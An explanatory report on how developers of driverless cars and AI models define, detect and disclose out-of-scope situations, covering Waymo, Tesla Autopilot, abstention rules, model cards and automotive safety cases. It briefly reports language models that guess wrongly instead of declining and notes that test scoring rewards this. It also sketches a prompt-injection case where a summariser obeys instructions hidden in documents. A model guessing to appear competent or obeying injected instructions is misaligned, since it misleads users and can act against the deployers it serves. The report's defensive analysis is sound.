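Waymo's cars are supposed to stop for school buses, so school buses are not a deliberate exclusion, but the January incident exposes a weakness in the fallback. The car did stop, and a person then mistakenly sent it on. Waymo had already tried to fix the cars' own behaviour after police or other authorities issued 12 citations connected with the problem. It installed new software in the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

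All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The assurance is much more believable when the advice conflicts with something the car can plainly sense, such as a wall, than when the car has asked a question because it cannot identify what is in front of it. If the software could reliably spot a wrong answer about the bus, it would have had little need to ask.

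Better staffing would address only part of the problem. Markey's office criticises Waymo for using overseas assistants who hold local driving licences instead of American ones, but the assistant in this case was in Michigan. A second assistant could check each answer about a school bus, or the car could wait until the stop arms folded in, regardless of the first assistant's answer. Either would delay the car, but with a school bus the delay is usually less than a minute, so waiting for the arms looks like the better rule.

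#### The San Francisco power cut

Remote help also fails when too many cars need it at once. The power cut of 20 December 2025 caused Waymo's backlog of confirmation requests. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 electricity customers at its peak, and that videos showed robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

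Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. If 15 requests arrive each minute, hardly any car waits more than a few seconds. If a power cut raises that to 40, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait half an hour, even though demand has risen less than threefold.

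The stopped cars then block one another, as some robotaxis did in San Francisco, according to an analysis from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free certain cars first, which is difficult if the system handles each car's request separately.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It also began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights were out. That should reduce the number of queries from the cars, but it also removes a check that Waymo introduced as a precaution, so the company is relying more on the cars' software in an unusual situation.

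### Abstaining

Software that classifies inputs or answers questions can respond to an unsupported case by giving no answer, which is called abstention. The share of cases it does answer is its coverage. For example, an eye-screening device abstains when it reports that a photograph is too poor to grade.

In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), the computer scientist C. K. Chow set out when a system should do this. Suppose that a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs d, a fraction of the cost of an error. Let p be the probability that the system gives to its most likely answer. If it answers, it will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of answering is 1 − p. The cost of abstaining is d. The system should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than d, or

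p < 1 − d

Suppose a wrong result from an eye-screening device costs $1,000 on average and an abstention costs $200, because a specialist then has to examine the patient. This makes d equal to 0.2, so the device should abstain when its highest probability is below 0.8. At a probability of 0.9, answering has an expected cost of $100, which is less than the $200 for the specialist. At 0.7, the expected cost is $300, so the device should send the patient to the specialist.

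Suppose the device screens 1,000 patients and its probabilities are accurate. It gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.99 for 600 of them, 0.9 for 250, 0.75 for 100 and 0.6 for 50. The results depend on where the developer sets the threshold.

| Abstain below | Coverage | Errors | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 76 | 7.6% | $76,000 |
| 0.7 | 95% | 56 | 5.9% | $66,000 |
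| 0.8 | 85% | 31 | 3.6% | $61,000 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | $86,000 |

Raising the threshold always lowers the error rate in this example, but it also lowers coverage. A threshold of 0.8 gives the lowest loss, as Chow's rule predicts. A developer that advertised only the 1% error rate in the last row would leave out the 400 patients who got no result.

Average coverage also doesn't show which patients the device abstains on. If all 150 abstentions at the 0.8 threshold came from people with cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, coverage would still be 85% overall but might be close to zero for people with cataracts. The developer would in effect have excluded them, whether or not it meant to.

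In this form, the rule treats all errors as equally bad, but missing a disease is usually worse than a false alarm. If a missed disease costs $5,000 and the device puts the chance of disease at 10%, reporting the eye as healthy has an expected cost of $500. A specialist visit costs $200, so the device should refer this patient even though it is 90% confident that the eye is healthy.

A more serious difficulty is that the rule needs accurate probabilities, and developers have the least reason to trust them in excluded situations. Suppose the device chooses between "diabetic eye disease" and "no diabetic eye disease". Its two probabilities add up to 100% for any photograph, including one of a condition it was never trained to find. It may be 97% confident that there is no diabetic eye disease and be right, while a patient with another condition goes home believing the eye is healthy. A developer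 may therefore add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, which can catch a strange photograph but not an ordinary one of a patient whose age or medical history falls outside the device's intended use.

#### How often language models guess

Language models can abstain by writing that they do not know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, the firm counts the share on which the model guessed wrongly instead of declining. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The range from 4% to 59% is large, though small differences would mean little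 because the models did not all run at the same effort setting.

The rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so a model that guesses often may still know more than one that rarely guesses. For example, a model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest gives 177 wrong answers, about 20% of all its answers. A model that answers only 400 correctly but guesses on 4% of the rest gives 24 wrong answers, about 6% of its answers. The first model's coverage is 88% and the second's is 42%. Which model is better depends on how harmful an error is, as in Chow's rule.

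Chow's rule also suggests one reason a model might guess. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An abstention then scores the same as an error, so d is 1 and the system should never abstain. A developer that trains or selects models with such tests rewards them for guessing.

How often a model declines questions it cannot answer is only a proxy for what it does in an excluded situation. A question can be within a model's scope even if the model does not know the answer, and a model might know the right dose of a medicine but explain it badly in Quechua, a language its developer never tested. A model that declines 96% of the questions it cannot answer in English might decline very few in Quechua, and only tests in Quechua would show this.

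### Warning the user and continuing

A warning leaves the decision to the user, who may have information the product lacks. A nurse who sees a notice that a chatbot is unreliable on children's doses can look up the dose elsewhere. A warning also takes little work to add, and it keeps the product useful for people who have no better option.

To warn users only in excluded situations, the product has to detect those situations, just as it would in order to stop. Many developers avoid this by always showing the same general warning, such as a line under every answer saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. Because the line never changes, it doesn't show users that an answer about a rare drug interaction needs more caution than one about French grammar. People soon stop reading it. A warning in English is also of little use to someone who is writing in Quechua because they don't read English.

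A warning in a car also has to come early enough for the driver to act. Uber's test car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any operator to prevent it.

### Limits that exist only on paper

If the product does not detect the excluded situation, it carries on as usual and records no error. The cars that drove past closure signs in Phoenix did this, and so does a language model that answers fluently in a language its developer never tested. The developer can look for such cases afterwards, for example by running a language detector over a sample of conversations and counting those in Quechua. This would not help the people in the sample, but it would show how often the situation arises.

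Sometimes the product could easily detect an excluded situation, but the developer has chosen not to make it do so. The best-known example is Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road. Tesla stated in the owner's manual that the steering feature, Autosteer, was meant for limited-access highways, which have ramps instead of junctions, but drivers could switch it on elsewhere.

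In May 2016 a driver using Autopilot near Williston, Florida, died when his Model S hit a truck crossing the highway. Traffic could cross that highway, so it was not the kind of road the manual specified for Autopilot. In its 2017 report on the crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. General Motors showed that this was technically possible the same year, when it launched Super Cruise, which works only on highways the company has mapped.

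Tesla did not adopt the restriction. In March 2019 another driver died in a similar crash with a crossing truck in Delray Beach, Florida. Tesla told the NTSB that limits of this kind did not apply to a driver-assistance system, because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it.

This argument has some merit, because the driver of a Tesla is legally in charge, can see the road and may have good reasons to use the system on a quiet road with a few junctions. But after a car has steered itself well for an hour, the driver has little reason to keep watching, and a driver who has stopped watching cannot make the decision Tesla assigned to them. Uber relied in the same way on an operator who was paid to watch. A Florida jury was not persuaded by the argument either. In 2025 it found Tesla partly responsible for the death of Naibel Benavides on another road with a junction.

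In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2 million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because Autosteer's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The new software made alerts more prominent, added checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from limited-access highways, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It did not block Autosteer away from those highways. The update moved Tesla from one of the six responses, continuing without noticing, to another, warning and continuing.

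In April 2024, NHTSA reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot had apparently played a part, and it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. It noted that cars with the new software had also crashed, and that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

In January 2026 Tesla stopped including Autosteer with new cars in the United States and Canada. Buyers who want the car to steer itself have to pay for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which Tesla offers for city streets as well as highways but still requires an attentive driver. For those cars, Tesla has removed the old boundary by widening the product's intended use. Older cars still have Autopilot, and the 2023 recall did not confine it to the roads named in the manual.

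## How model cards and system cards state what is out of scope

A model card is a document in which the developer describes an AI model, its uses and its limits, much as Tesla's owner's manual describes the limits of Autosteer. A system card covers a whole AI product, including the filters and other safeguards around the model. A language model often cannot detect that someone is using it outside its scope, so the card may be the only place where an exclusion appears.

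### The fields of a model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They noted that makers of electronic components publish datasheets on how each part performs under different conditions, but developers of machine-learning models had no similar practice. They suggested a one- or two-page card for every released model. Developers can state exclusions in four of the card's fields. The table illustrates these fields with the paper's sample card for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

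| Field | What the developer enters | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind | Adding cartoon smiles to photos, finding smiling photos, describing images to blind people |
| Out-of-scope uses | Related uses that people might try | Detecting emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance, and which of them the developer tested | Tested by gender and age, but not by race, skin type, camera or lighting |
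| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the test data | The test data do not record race or skin type, a known source of unequal errors |

Mitchell and colleagues based the out-of-scope field on warning labels for food and toys. They wanted developers to consider what people might plausibly try, including uses that belong to a similar technology. For example, someone could easily mistake a smile detector for an emotion detector. The detector's card rules out emotion detection because the people who labelled the training photographs recorded only whether a face appeared to smile.

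The factors field contains two lists, one of conditions that could affect the model and one of conditions the developer tested. Anything only on the first list is a condition the developer knows about but has not tested, like Quechua in the earlier example. The smile detector's developers also explained that their gap exists because no public collection of smiling faces had the labels they needed.

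The researchers also found that the model's "smiling" labels were wrong more often for older men than for other groups. They suggested training it on more pictures of older men and did not put that group out of scope, so this weakness is a known defect.

The paper's other sample card describes a model that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. A warning about those words would have been essential for version 1 but misleading for version 5, so the researchers wanted developers to update the card with every release. The card also rules out fully automated moderation. The model cannot enforce that limit, because it receives the same comment whether or not a person will review the score.

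A model card's accuracy depends on the developer's honesty. Mitchell and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards well enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended outside audits alongside the cards.

### Usable exclusions and boilerplate

One of the paper's sample entries is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). A deployer can enforce this limit by counting tokens and blocking shorter texts. Another entry limits a model to black-and-white images and directs readers to a different model for colour images.

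A general warning is much harder to act on. Google Cloud lists "edge cases" among the limitations of its Gemini products and defines them as unusual, rare or exceptional situations that the training data do not represent well. It warns that the model may be overconfident or misinterpret the context in such cases. A hospital that reads this has to guess which of its patients' questions were rare in Gemini's training data.

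A usable exclusion names the language, input or setting and gives the developer's reason and evidence, because these affect what a deployer should do. Suppose a card says only that Quechua is unsupported, so a clinic in Peru can't tell why. If the developer never tested Quechua, the clinic could hire Quechua speakers and test the model itself. If the developer tested 500 medical questions and found dangerous advice in 60 of the answers, the clinic should not use the model with patients who write in Quechua.

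Nobody can list every situation a general-purpose model will handle badly. Google Cloud points out that language models are so versatile that their unintended outputs are difficult to predict. A general warning is therefore reasonable for failures nobody has found yet, but developers should be specific about the situations they already know, and languages are particularly easy to list.

Google has written more specific limitations for products with a narrower purpose. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* states that background noise may distort live translation when the speaker is already using the target language and the feature is set to echo it. A call centre could turn that setting off. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card*, which covers a video generator, lists problems with complex motion, accurate text and consistency across a series of edits. Google still offers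 the product for making and editing videos, so these limitations are closer to known defects than to exclusions, but a film studio can plan around them.

### How many cards mention limits

The largest count, *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, as of October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. An automated search of the 32,111 cards for keywords associated with each standard section found a training section in 74.3% and a limitations section in only 17.4%, or about 5,600 cards. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section.

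A limitations section doesn't necessarily state an exclusion. Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences in these sections by topic and found that 30.1% of the sections discussed the limits of the training data and 27.2% the limits of the model. Disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is "not intended for production", appeared in 11.6% of all limitations sections but in about 89% of those for the 100 most-downloaded models. Of the sections on uses, 8.1% described improper or out-of-scope uses, which is the closest thing to a count of exclusions.

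The time it takes to write a card does not fully explain the gaps. In the same study, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes for each. The models' weekly downloads rose moderately compared with those of similar models, so the fuller cards do not seem to have put people off. Forty minutes is enough to write down what is already known about a model, but testing how well it works in a language such as Quechua would take longer.

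*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent count, using data collected in January 2026. It covers the 500 most-downloaded models with openly available weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

| What the researchers looked for | Models out of 500 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any model card | 498 | 99.6% |
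| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |

The two studies measured different things in different sets of cards, so their figures of 17.4% and 75.2% do not show a rise. Liang and colleagues looked for a limitations section in every card on the site. Chae and colleagues looked for safety-related keywords in the cards of very popular models. Their keywords came from a list of AI risks published by NIST, the American standards agency, and the most common topics were information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. A card could therefore score well by describing the model's resistance to hackers without excluding anything, and a stated limit such as "English only" would not count toward its score.

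The researchers left the policy for Alibaba's Qwen models out of the figure for acceptable use policies, which list permitted and forbidden uses, because neither the cards nor the licences refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would have raised the figure to about 40%. Acceptable use policies mostly forbid harmful uses, so they are closer to policy refusals than to deliberate exclusions.

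Chae and colleagues found that popularity did not predict how thorough a card was. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety keywords, while the developer mattered much more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords and Qwen cards few. This is compatible with Liang and colleagues' finding that limitations sections were more common in the top 100 cards, because that study compared the top 100 with everything on the site, including thousands of hobby projects, while all 500 models in the later study were popular.

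The 2026 study also criticises many existing safety sections for relying on phrases such as "may generate harmful content" without describing the failures the developer observed or the conditions that caused them.

In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 18 cards of popular Hugging Face models and, using a keyword check, found material on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of them. With only 18 cards, the true share could be anywhere from about 44% to 84%. It is probably lower than 12 out of 18, because the sampled cards were about twice as long as those of popular models in general. They single out the card for the image generator Stable Diffusion v1-4, which has separate sections on misuse, out-of-scope use, limitations and bias.

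*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics. Five of the ten were chosen from cards that earlier researchers had praised. All ten described the quality of the data, training or test results, but they contained hardly any explanation of the factors that affect accuracy, even though the original format has a field for them. This is the most worrying result for exclusions, because developers would use that field to admit that they had not tested a group or a language.

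None of these studies measured exclusions directly. To do so, researchers would have to read each card and record which situations it rules out, why, and on what evidence.

### What the leading developers disclose

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all publish cards for their main models, though sometimes late. According to Fortune (2025), Google promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' limitations and their appropriate and inappropriate uses. By April 2025 it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. A spokesperson told the magazine on 2 April that one was "forthcoming", but it had not appeared a week later. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, now lists a card for that model dated 27 June 2025.

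#### Google's chain of cards

Google DeepMind's card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (September 2026) lists mostly general limitations. The model may hallucinate (present false information as fact), and it may sometimes be slow or time out. Google also warns that the model's knowledge extends to March 2026 in some domains but only to January 2025 in others. It doesn't name the domains, which makes the warning less useful. A financial adviser, for example, can't tell from the card whether the model's knowledge of tax law ends at the earlier date.

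For more on the limitations, Google refers the reader to the card for *Gemini 3.7 Flash*. That card links to the one for *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), which links to the one for *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. From there, the links lead to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* and then the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). A reader who follows every link has to open six documents, including the original card. Google's index dates the last one 18 November 2025, before the cards for all five Flash models, so it cannot include weaknesses that Google discovered only in those models.

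Cross-references between model cards avoid repetition, which makes sense if a new model shares its predecessor's limits. But readers cannot tell which old limits still apply. The toxicity model improved greatly between versions 1 and 5, so a chain of references from its latest card back to its first would have led readers to a warning that was no longer true.

#### Anthropic's blocked tasks

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes one model released in two forms. Fable is available for general use and has additional safeguards that keep it from doing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge can help both defenders and attackers. Mythos has a different level of safeguards.

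These limits matter to deployers because a security firm that chose Fable, for example, might find that it refuses some of the firm's work. But the limits are policy refusals, so a deployer can't learn from them which permitted tasks the model does badly.

Anthropic's announcement of the next version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports benchmark scores with the safeguards on unless it notes otherwise. That is the better choice for deployers, because that is how they will use the model.

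#### OpenAI's limits on its own evidence

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later. In the revision, OpenAI added that finding no failures in tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, and that readers should also consider the remaining failures and the limits of its monitoring.

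This addresses untested situations, which developers often fail to mention, but it covers all of them at once, so it cannot help a deployer decide between two particular uses. The card's change log is more practical. A deployer who read the card on 4 September can see that OpenAI has changed its account of the tests and can check whether the change matters.

OpenAI's shorter safety overview mostly compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. For example, it reports that Astra responds more safely to difficult requests and applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18. These comparisons can help a company decide whether to upgrade, but a school would also need to know how often Astra still fails to apply those limits, and in what kinds of conversation.

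### Languages as an example

Meta's model card for Llama 3.1, a language model released in July 2024, listed eight supported languages (English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai) and put all others out of scope. Meta had also trained the model on text in other languages, and it could write in some of them, but the card listed only those that met Meta's thresholds for safety and helpfulness. Developers could adapt the model to another language, but would then be responsible for its safety in that language.

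Meta's card listed the languages the company supported, so readers could tell that it did not support an unlisted language such as Quechua. Nuro's description of the weather its delivery robots can handle likewise excludes any weather it doesn't mention.

Google DeepMind claims much broader coverage in *Gemma 4 31B*, the card for one of its open models, which describes "multilingual support in over 140 languages". Meta counted only languages that passed its tests, whereas another developer might count a language because the training data included it. The totals therefore don't show that Gemma 4 works well in 17 times as many languages as Llama 3.1 did. If Gemma 4 supports Quechua, dangerous medical advice in that language would be a defect, but Quechua speakers can't tell from a total whether their language is included.

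The card for Gemini 3.8 Flash reports a test of safety in several languages, on which a lower score is better. The model scored 5.4 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Google acknowledges that safety in languages other than English "regressed slightly". Google staff reviewed the flagged answers and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious, so safety may have declined less than the score indicates.

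But the card doesn't list the languages, and an average can hide a large change in a few of them. Suppose the test gave equal weight to 20 languages. A rise of 5.4 points could mean that every language got worse by 5.4 points, or that two got worse by 54 points and the other 18 stayed the same. In the second case, a deployer serving speakers of those two languages should not upgrade, though most others could do so safely. Google could resolve this by publishing each language's score, which it must already have to calculate the average.

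A language exclusion can also be left out when someone adapts a model. Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama 3.1 on its customer-service records and publishes the result under a new name, with a card that omits Meta's list of supported languages. Deployers may assume that the new model supports any language it can write. Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, and Chae and colleagues found that they rarely disclose this in a standard way. Deployers may therefore not know which older card to consult.

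### Weaknesses that a vendor does not plan to fix

Vendors sometimes decide not to fix a weakness that a researcher or customer has reported, perhaps because they believe deployers are better placed to deal with it.

*Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), engineers at the software company Red Hat, recommends that model cards include a "scope" field to exclude known issues that the producer has "no intent or ability to resolve". It would help if the card stated whether the producer lacks the intent or the ability. If the producer is unable to resolve an issue, a deployer probably can't either and should avoid the use altogether. If the producer merely doesn't intend to, a deployer with enough money or a special need might succeed.

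Suppose a model that summarises documents sometimes obeys instructions that an outsider has hidden in them. The vendor could try to train the model to ignore such instructions, but might conclude that no training will work every time and that deployers should limit what the model can do. Unless deployers know about this decision, they may connect the model to their customers' accounts instead of taking precautions such as stopping it from sending emails while it reads files from strangers.

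Waymo could keep its own cars away from flood-prone roads by changing their maps. The developer of a model that anyone can download has no such control, so only the deployer can keep the model out of an unsupported situation. When the model card lists a situation as out of scope, the deployer in effect has to enforce that limit and pay for doing so.

Cloud vendors divide the work with customers in a similar way. Google Cloud tells customers that they may need to consider further limitations when they build its models into their own products, and that they remain responsible for complying with its use policies. It also encourages them to choose safety filters and confidence thresholds that suit their business. Microsoft publishes "transparency notes" for its Copilot assistants. Sidhpurwala and colleagues regard these notes as equivalent to system cards because they cover failure modes and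 the controls available to deployers. These documents have no common structure, so a company comparing two vendors may find the same limit under "limitations" in one document and "responsible use" in the other, or miss it.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues also propose giving each safety hazard an identification number, as the software industry does for security flaws, so that everyone refers to it by the same name. They present the numbers mainly as a way to communicate about flaws the developer has fixed. The numbers would be at least as useful for flaws the developer has decided not to fix, because deployers have to keep guarding against those after every update.

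## How automotive safety cases treat excluded driving conditions

A model card can list a use as out of scope without showing how anyone will prevent that use. Regulators of driverless cars have begun to ask for more than this. They want developers to describe or submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions.

### The parts of a safety case

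A safety case contains claims about a system, evidence for them and an argument that connects the two. Safety engineers often record the context of each claim and the assumptions behind it as well. HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, recommends that regulators use safety cases to judge driverless vehicles instead of prescribing fixed rules, because the technology is changing quickly and engineers have no standard method of proving it safe. The table shows the parts of a safety case for an imaginary robotaxi service that excludes dense fog.

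| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that the developer has to support | The robotaxi is acceptably safe within its operational design domain (ODD) |
| Context | The conditions in which the claim applies | Mapped streets in one city, speeds up to 45 mph, visibility of at least 100 metres |
| Assumption | Something the developer takes as true without proving it | Weather stations report visibility accurately for the streets around them |
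| Evidence | Test results, analyses and records | Simulations, track tests and road tests in clear air and light fog |
| Argument | The reasoning from the evidence to the claim | Why those tests cover the conditions the car will meet |

If a developer excludes dense fog from a car's operational design domain (ODD), it records the exclusion in the safety case as context for the claim that the car is safe within its ODD. The developer then doesn't have to prove that the car can provide normal service in dense fog, which saves a lot of work. But the exclusion also weakens the claim. A car could be "safe within its ODD" and still crash every time it entered dense fog, because those crashes would happen outside the ODD.

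The risk to passengers and other road users includes both parts:

total risk = (1 − q) × r₁ + q × r₂

Here q is the share of trips that run into an excluded condition, r₁ is the chance of an injury on a trip that stays within the ODD, and r₂ is the chance on a trip that does not. Suppose r₁ is one in 10 million, and q and r₂ are each one in 1,000. Dense fog, the excluded condition, then causes one injury per million trips, and everything else causes one per 10 million. The excluded 0.1% of trips therefore account for about 91% of the injuries.

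The developer therefore needs a second claim, that the car stays within its ODD or responds safely when it can't. To support this claim, the developer has to show that it can measure the ODD's limits, that it doesn't send cars beyond them, that a car detects when conditions change during a trip, and that the car can then safely leave those conditions or stop.

### Dense fog, step by step

"Dense fog" is too vague for software to apply, so the developer needs a number. The car must be able to stop within the distance it can see. At speed v, with reaction time t and braking rate a, its stopping distance is

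d = v × t + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 45 mph (20.1 metres per second) needs about 50 metres to stop on a damp road if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A limit of 100 metres is roughly double that distance.

However, the car may overestimate visibility. If it can do so by up to 25%, a true visibility of 100 metres may read as 125. To stay within the limit, the car has to treat any reading below 125 metres as dense fog, so the company will lose some trips that the car could have made. Human visibility is also a poor guide to what the sensors can detect, since fog scatters a lidar's laser light but affects radar much less. It might be better to base the limit on the distance at which the car reliably detects a pedestrian.

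The company can then stop offering rides in a district when weather stations report visibility near the limit. This fails if the assumption about the stations is wrong, for example if an airport station reports clear air while fog fills a valley ten miles away. Sending cars around the valley could create other problems, such as a freeway or a difficult junction on the detour. HORIBA MIRA cites British guidance on vehicle trials, which warns that a route that avoids one feature of an ODD may add others.

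Some cars will still meet fog on the way. Suppose visibility falls steadily from 300 metres to 50 over a 200-metre stretch of road. A car travelling at 45 mph covers the stretch in ten seconds. Visibility reaches the 100-metre limit after eight seconds, and two seconds later it is about equal to the car's stopping distance. If the car hasn't slowed down by then, it will soon be going too fast to stop for a person standing in the road. Setting the trigger at 125 metres gives the car one more second to slow down.

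To be 95% confident that the car detects at least 99% of fog banks in time, the developer needs about 300 encounters without a miss. The fog in those encounters also has to resemble the fog the car will meet. Driving through the same artificial fog 300 times on a test track is weak evidence that the car will detect fog at night, when headlights light it up.

If the car stops in its lane in dense fog, drivers behind it may not see it in time. It would often be safer to slow to 15 mph, at which the car needs only about 8 metres to stop, and look for a side street. But then the car has to drive through dense fog for a minute or two, which the developer excluded. The developer therefore still has to test the car in dense fog, but the tests only have to show that it can make a short, slow drive to a safe place, rather than run a normal taxi service.

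Suppose the service makes a million trips a year, and 1,000 of them run into dense fog despite its weather rules. If the cars detect the fog on 99% of those trips, they drive on as usual on the other ten. If they stop somewhere dangerous on 2% of the 990 trips where they detect it, that adds about 20 trips. If one of these roughly 30 trips injures someone, the rate is one injury per million trips, as in the earlier calculation.

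A perfect detector would prevent ten of the 30 failures, while weather rules that kept out twice as much fog might prevent 15. The rules would probably prevent fewer than that, because they would mostly catch fog that forms slowly and covers a wide area. The remaining fog would be sudden and patchy, which is the hardest kind for a car to detect in time, so a developer that measured its 99% figure in ordinary fog would not have tested the kind its cars would still encounter.

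### The ODD and the place of deployment

HORIBA MIRA distinguishes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the designers intended the car to handle, from the target operating domain (TOD), the place where a company will use it. Ideally, the ODD covers the whole TOD. Where it doesn't, exclusions cause harm because the company is using the car in conditions its designers left out.

The report gives the example of a vehicle designed for roundabouts with a radius of 4 to 25 metres. If the roundabouts on its route have radii between 4 and 15 metres, the vehicle can handle them all, and its ability to use larger ones doesn't matter on that route. But if a survey then finds one with a radius of 3.8 metres, the company has to change the vehicle or the route.

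A company can find small roundabouts by surveying the roads because they are fixed, but it has to rely on weather records to describe fog. The same exclusion can also have very different effects in two cities. Suppose the fog service moves from a desert city, where one trip in 1,000 runs into dense fog, to a coastal city, where one in 50 does. The car, its ODD and its fallback haven't changed, but fog now causes 20 injuries per million trips instead of one, so a safety case that was convincing in the first city would be unacceptable in the second.

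HORIBA MIRA uses a third term, the current operating domain, for a vehicle's surroundings at a given moment. Those surroundings may fall outside both the ODD and even a carefully described TOD, for example if smoke from a factory fire covers a street in a city that never has fog.

HORIBA MIRA recommends two safety cases, one from the manufacturer about the vehicle and one from the operator about the particular deployment. It would not let a company test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then start a service in Milton Keynes. Some of the people it consulted objected that testing in every location would make expansion hard, and wanted regulators to approve a vehicle once for use anywhere. HORIBA MIRA accepts this as a long-term ambition but considers it unrealistic for the foreseeable future, because roads vary too much. It would allow less local testing if the manufacturer had already shown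 that its vehicles cope in similar places.

A calculation in the report supports this caution. If engineers describe a driving scenario with 20 parameters, such as lane width and a cyclist's speed, and divide each into ten levels, they get 10²⁰ combinations. A computer that simulated a billion of them every second would need about 3,200 years. Excluding dense fog still leaves 7 × 10¹⁹ combinations if that removes three of the ten visibility levels. Limiting the service to a few known streets can remove far more, because it fixes the lane widths, junctions and speed limits. Even then, engineers can only test a sample of the combinations, and they should include visibilities just above and below the fog limit.

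### What the standards ask

Four engineering standards deal with different parts of this argument. None of them sets a visibility below which a car must stop.

#### UL 4600

UL 4600 is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. According to HORIBA MIRA, the 2020 edition refers to the operational design domain (ODD) in only a few places and does not specify which conditions a developer should define. The edition requires tests that sample the situations a car could reasonably be expected to meet within its ODD, so a developer that describes its ODD vaguely will struggle to show it has tested enough.

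The standard also includes a concept from aviation, the minimum equipment list, which lists the parts that must be working for a vehicle to operate in a particular way. If the fog service's car lost a radar, for example, it might have to treat any visibility below 200 metres as too low. A car driving in 150-metre visibility would then be outside its permitted conditions even though the fog had not changed. The safety case has to cover such equipment failures too, so the car must monitor its own equipment as well as the weather.

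#### ISO 21448

The ISO 21448 standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Based on the 2019 version of the standard, HORIBA MIRA describes three ways a developer can deal with a hazardous scenario it has identified. The developer can improve the car, reduce the car's scope to avoid the scenario, or argue that the scenario is rare enough for the remaining risk to be acceptable.

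A developer that excludes fog from its car's operating conditions has to show that the car stays out of fog. A developer that argues only that fog is rare has not excluded it. The car may still drive in fog, so the developer has to show how often fog occurs and how much harm follows. A developer that excludes fog on paper and then relies on its rarity has not properly supported either argument.

#### ISO 34503 and ISO/TS 5083

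ISO 34503 (2023) provides a common vocabulary for describing an operational design domain. It builds on a British specification, PAS 1883, which divides conditions into scenery, the environment and moving elements such as traffic. HORIBA MIRA found the British list of environmental conditions useful as a checklist, because it includes conditions that engineers might not think of in a meeting. But the company criticised the specification for covering moving elements in too little detail and for not requiring developers to name the place where they will use the vehicle.

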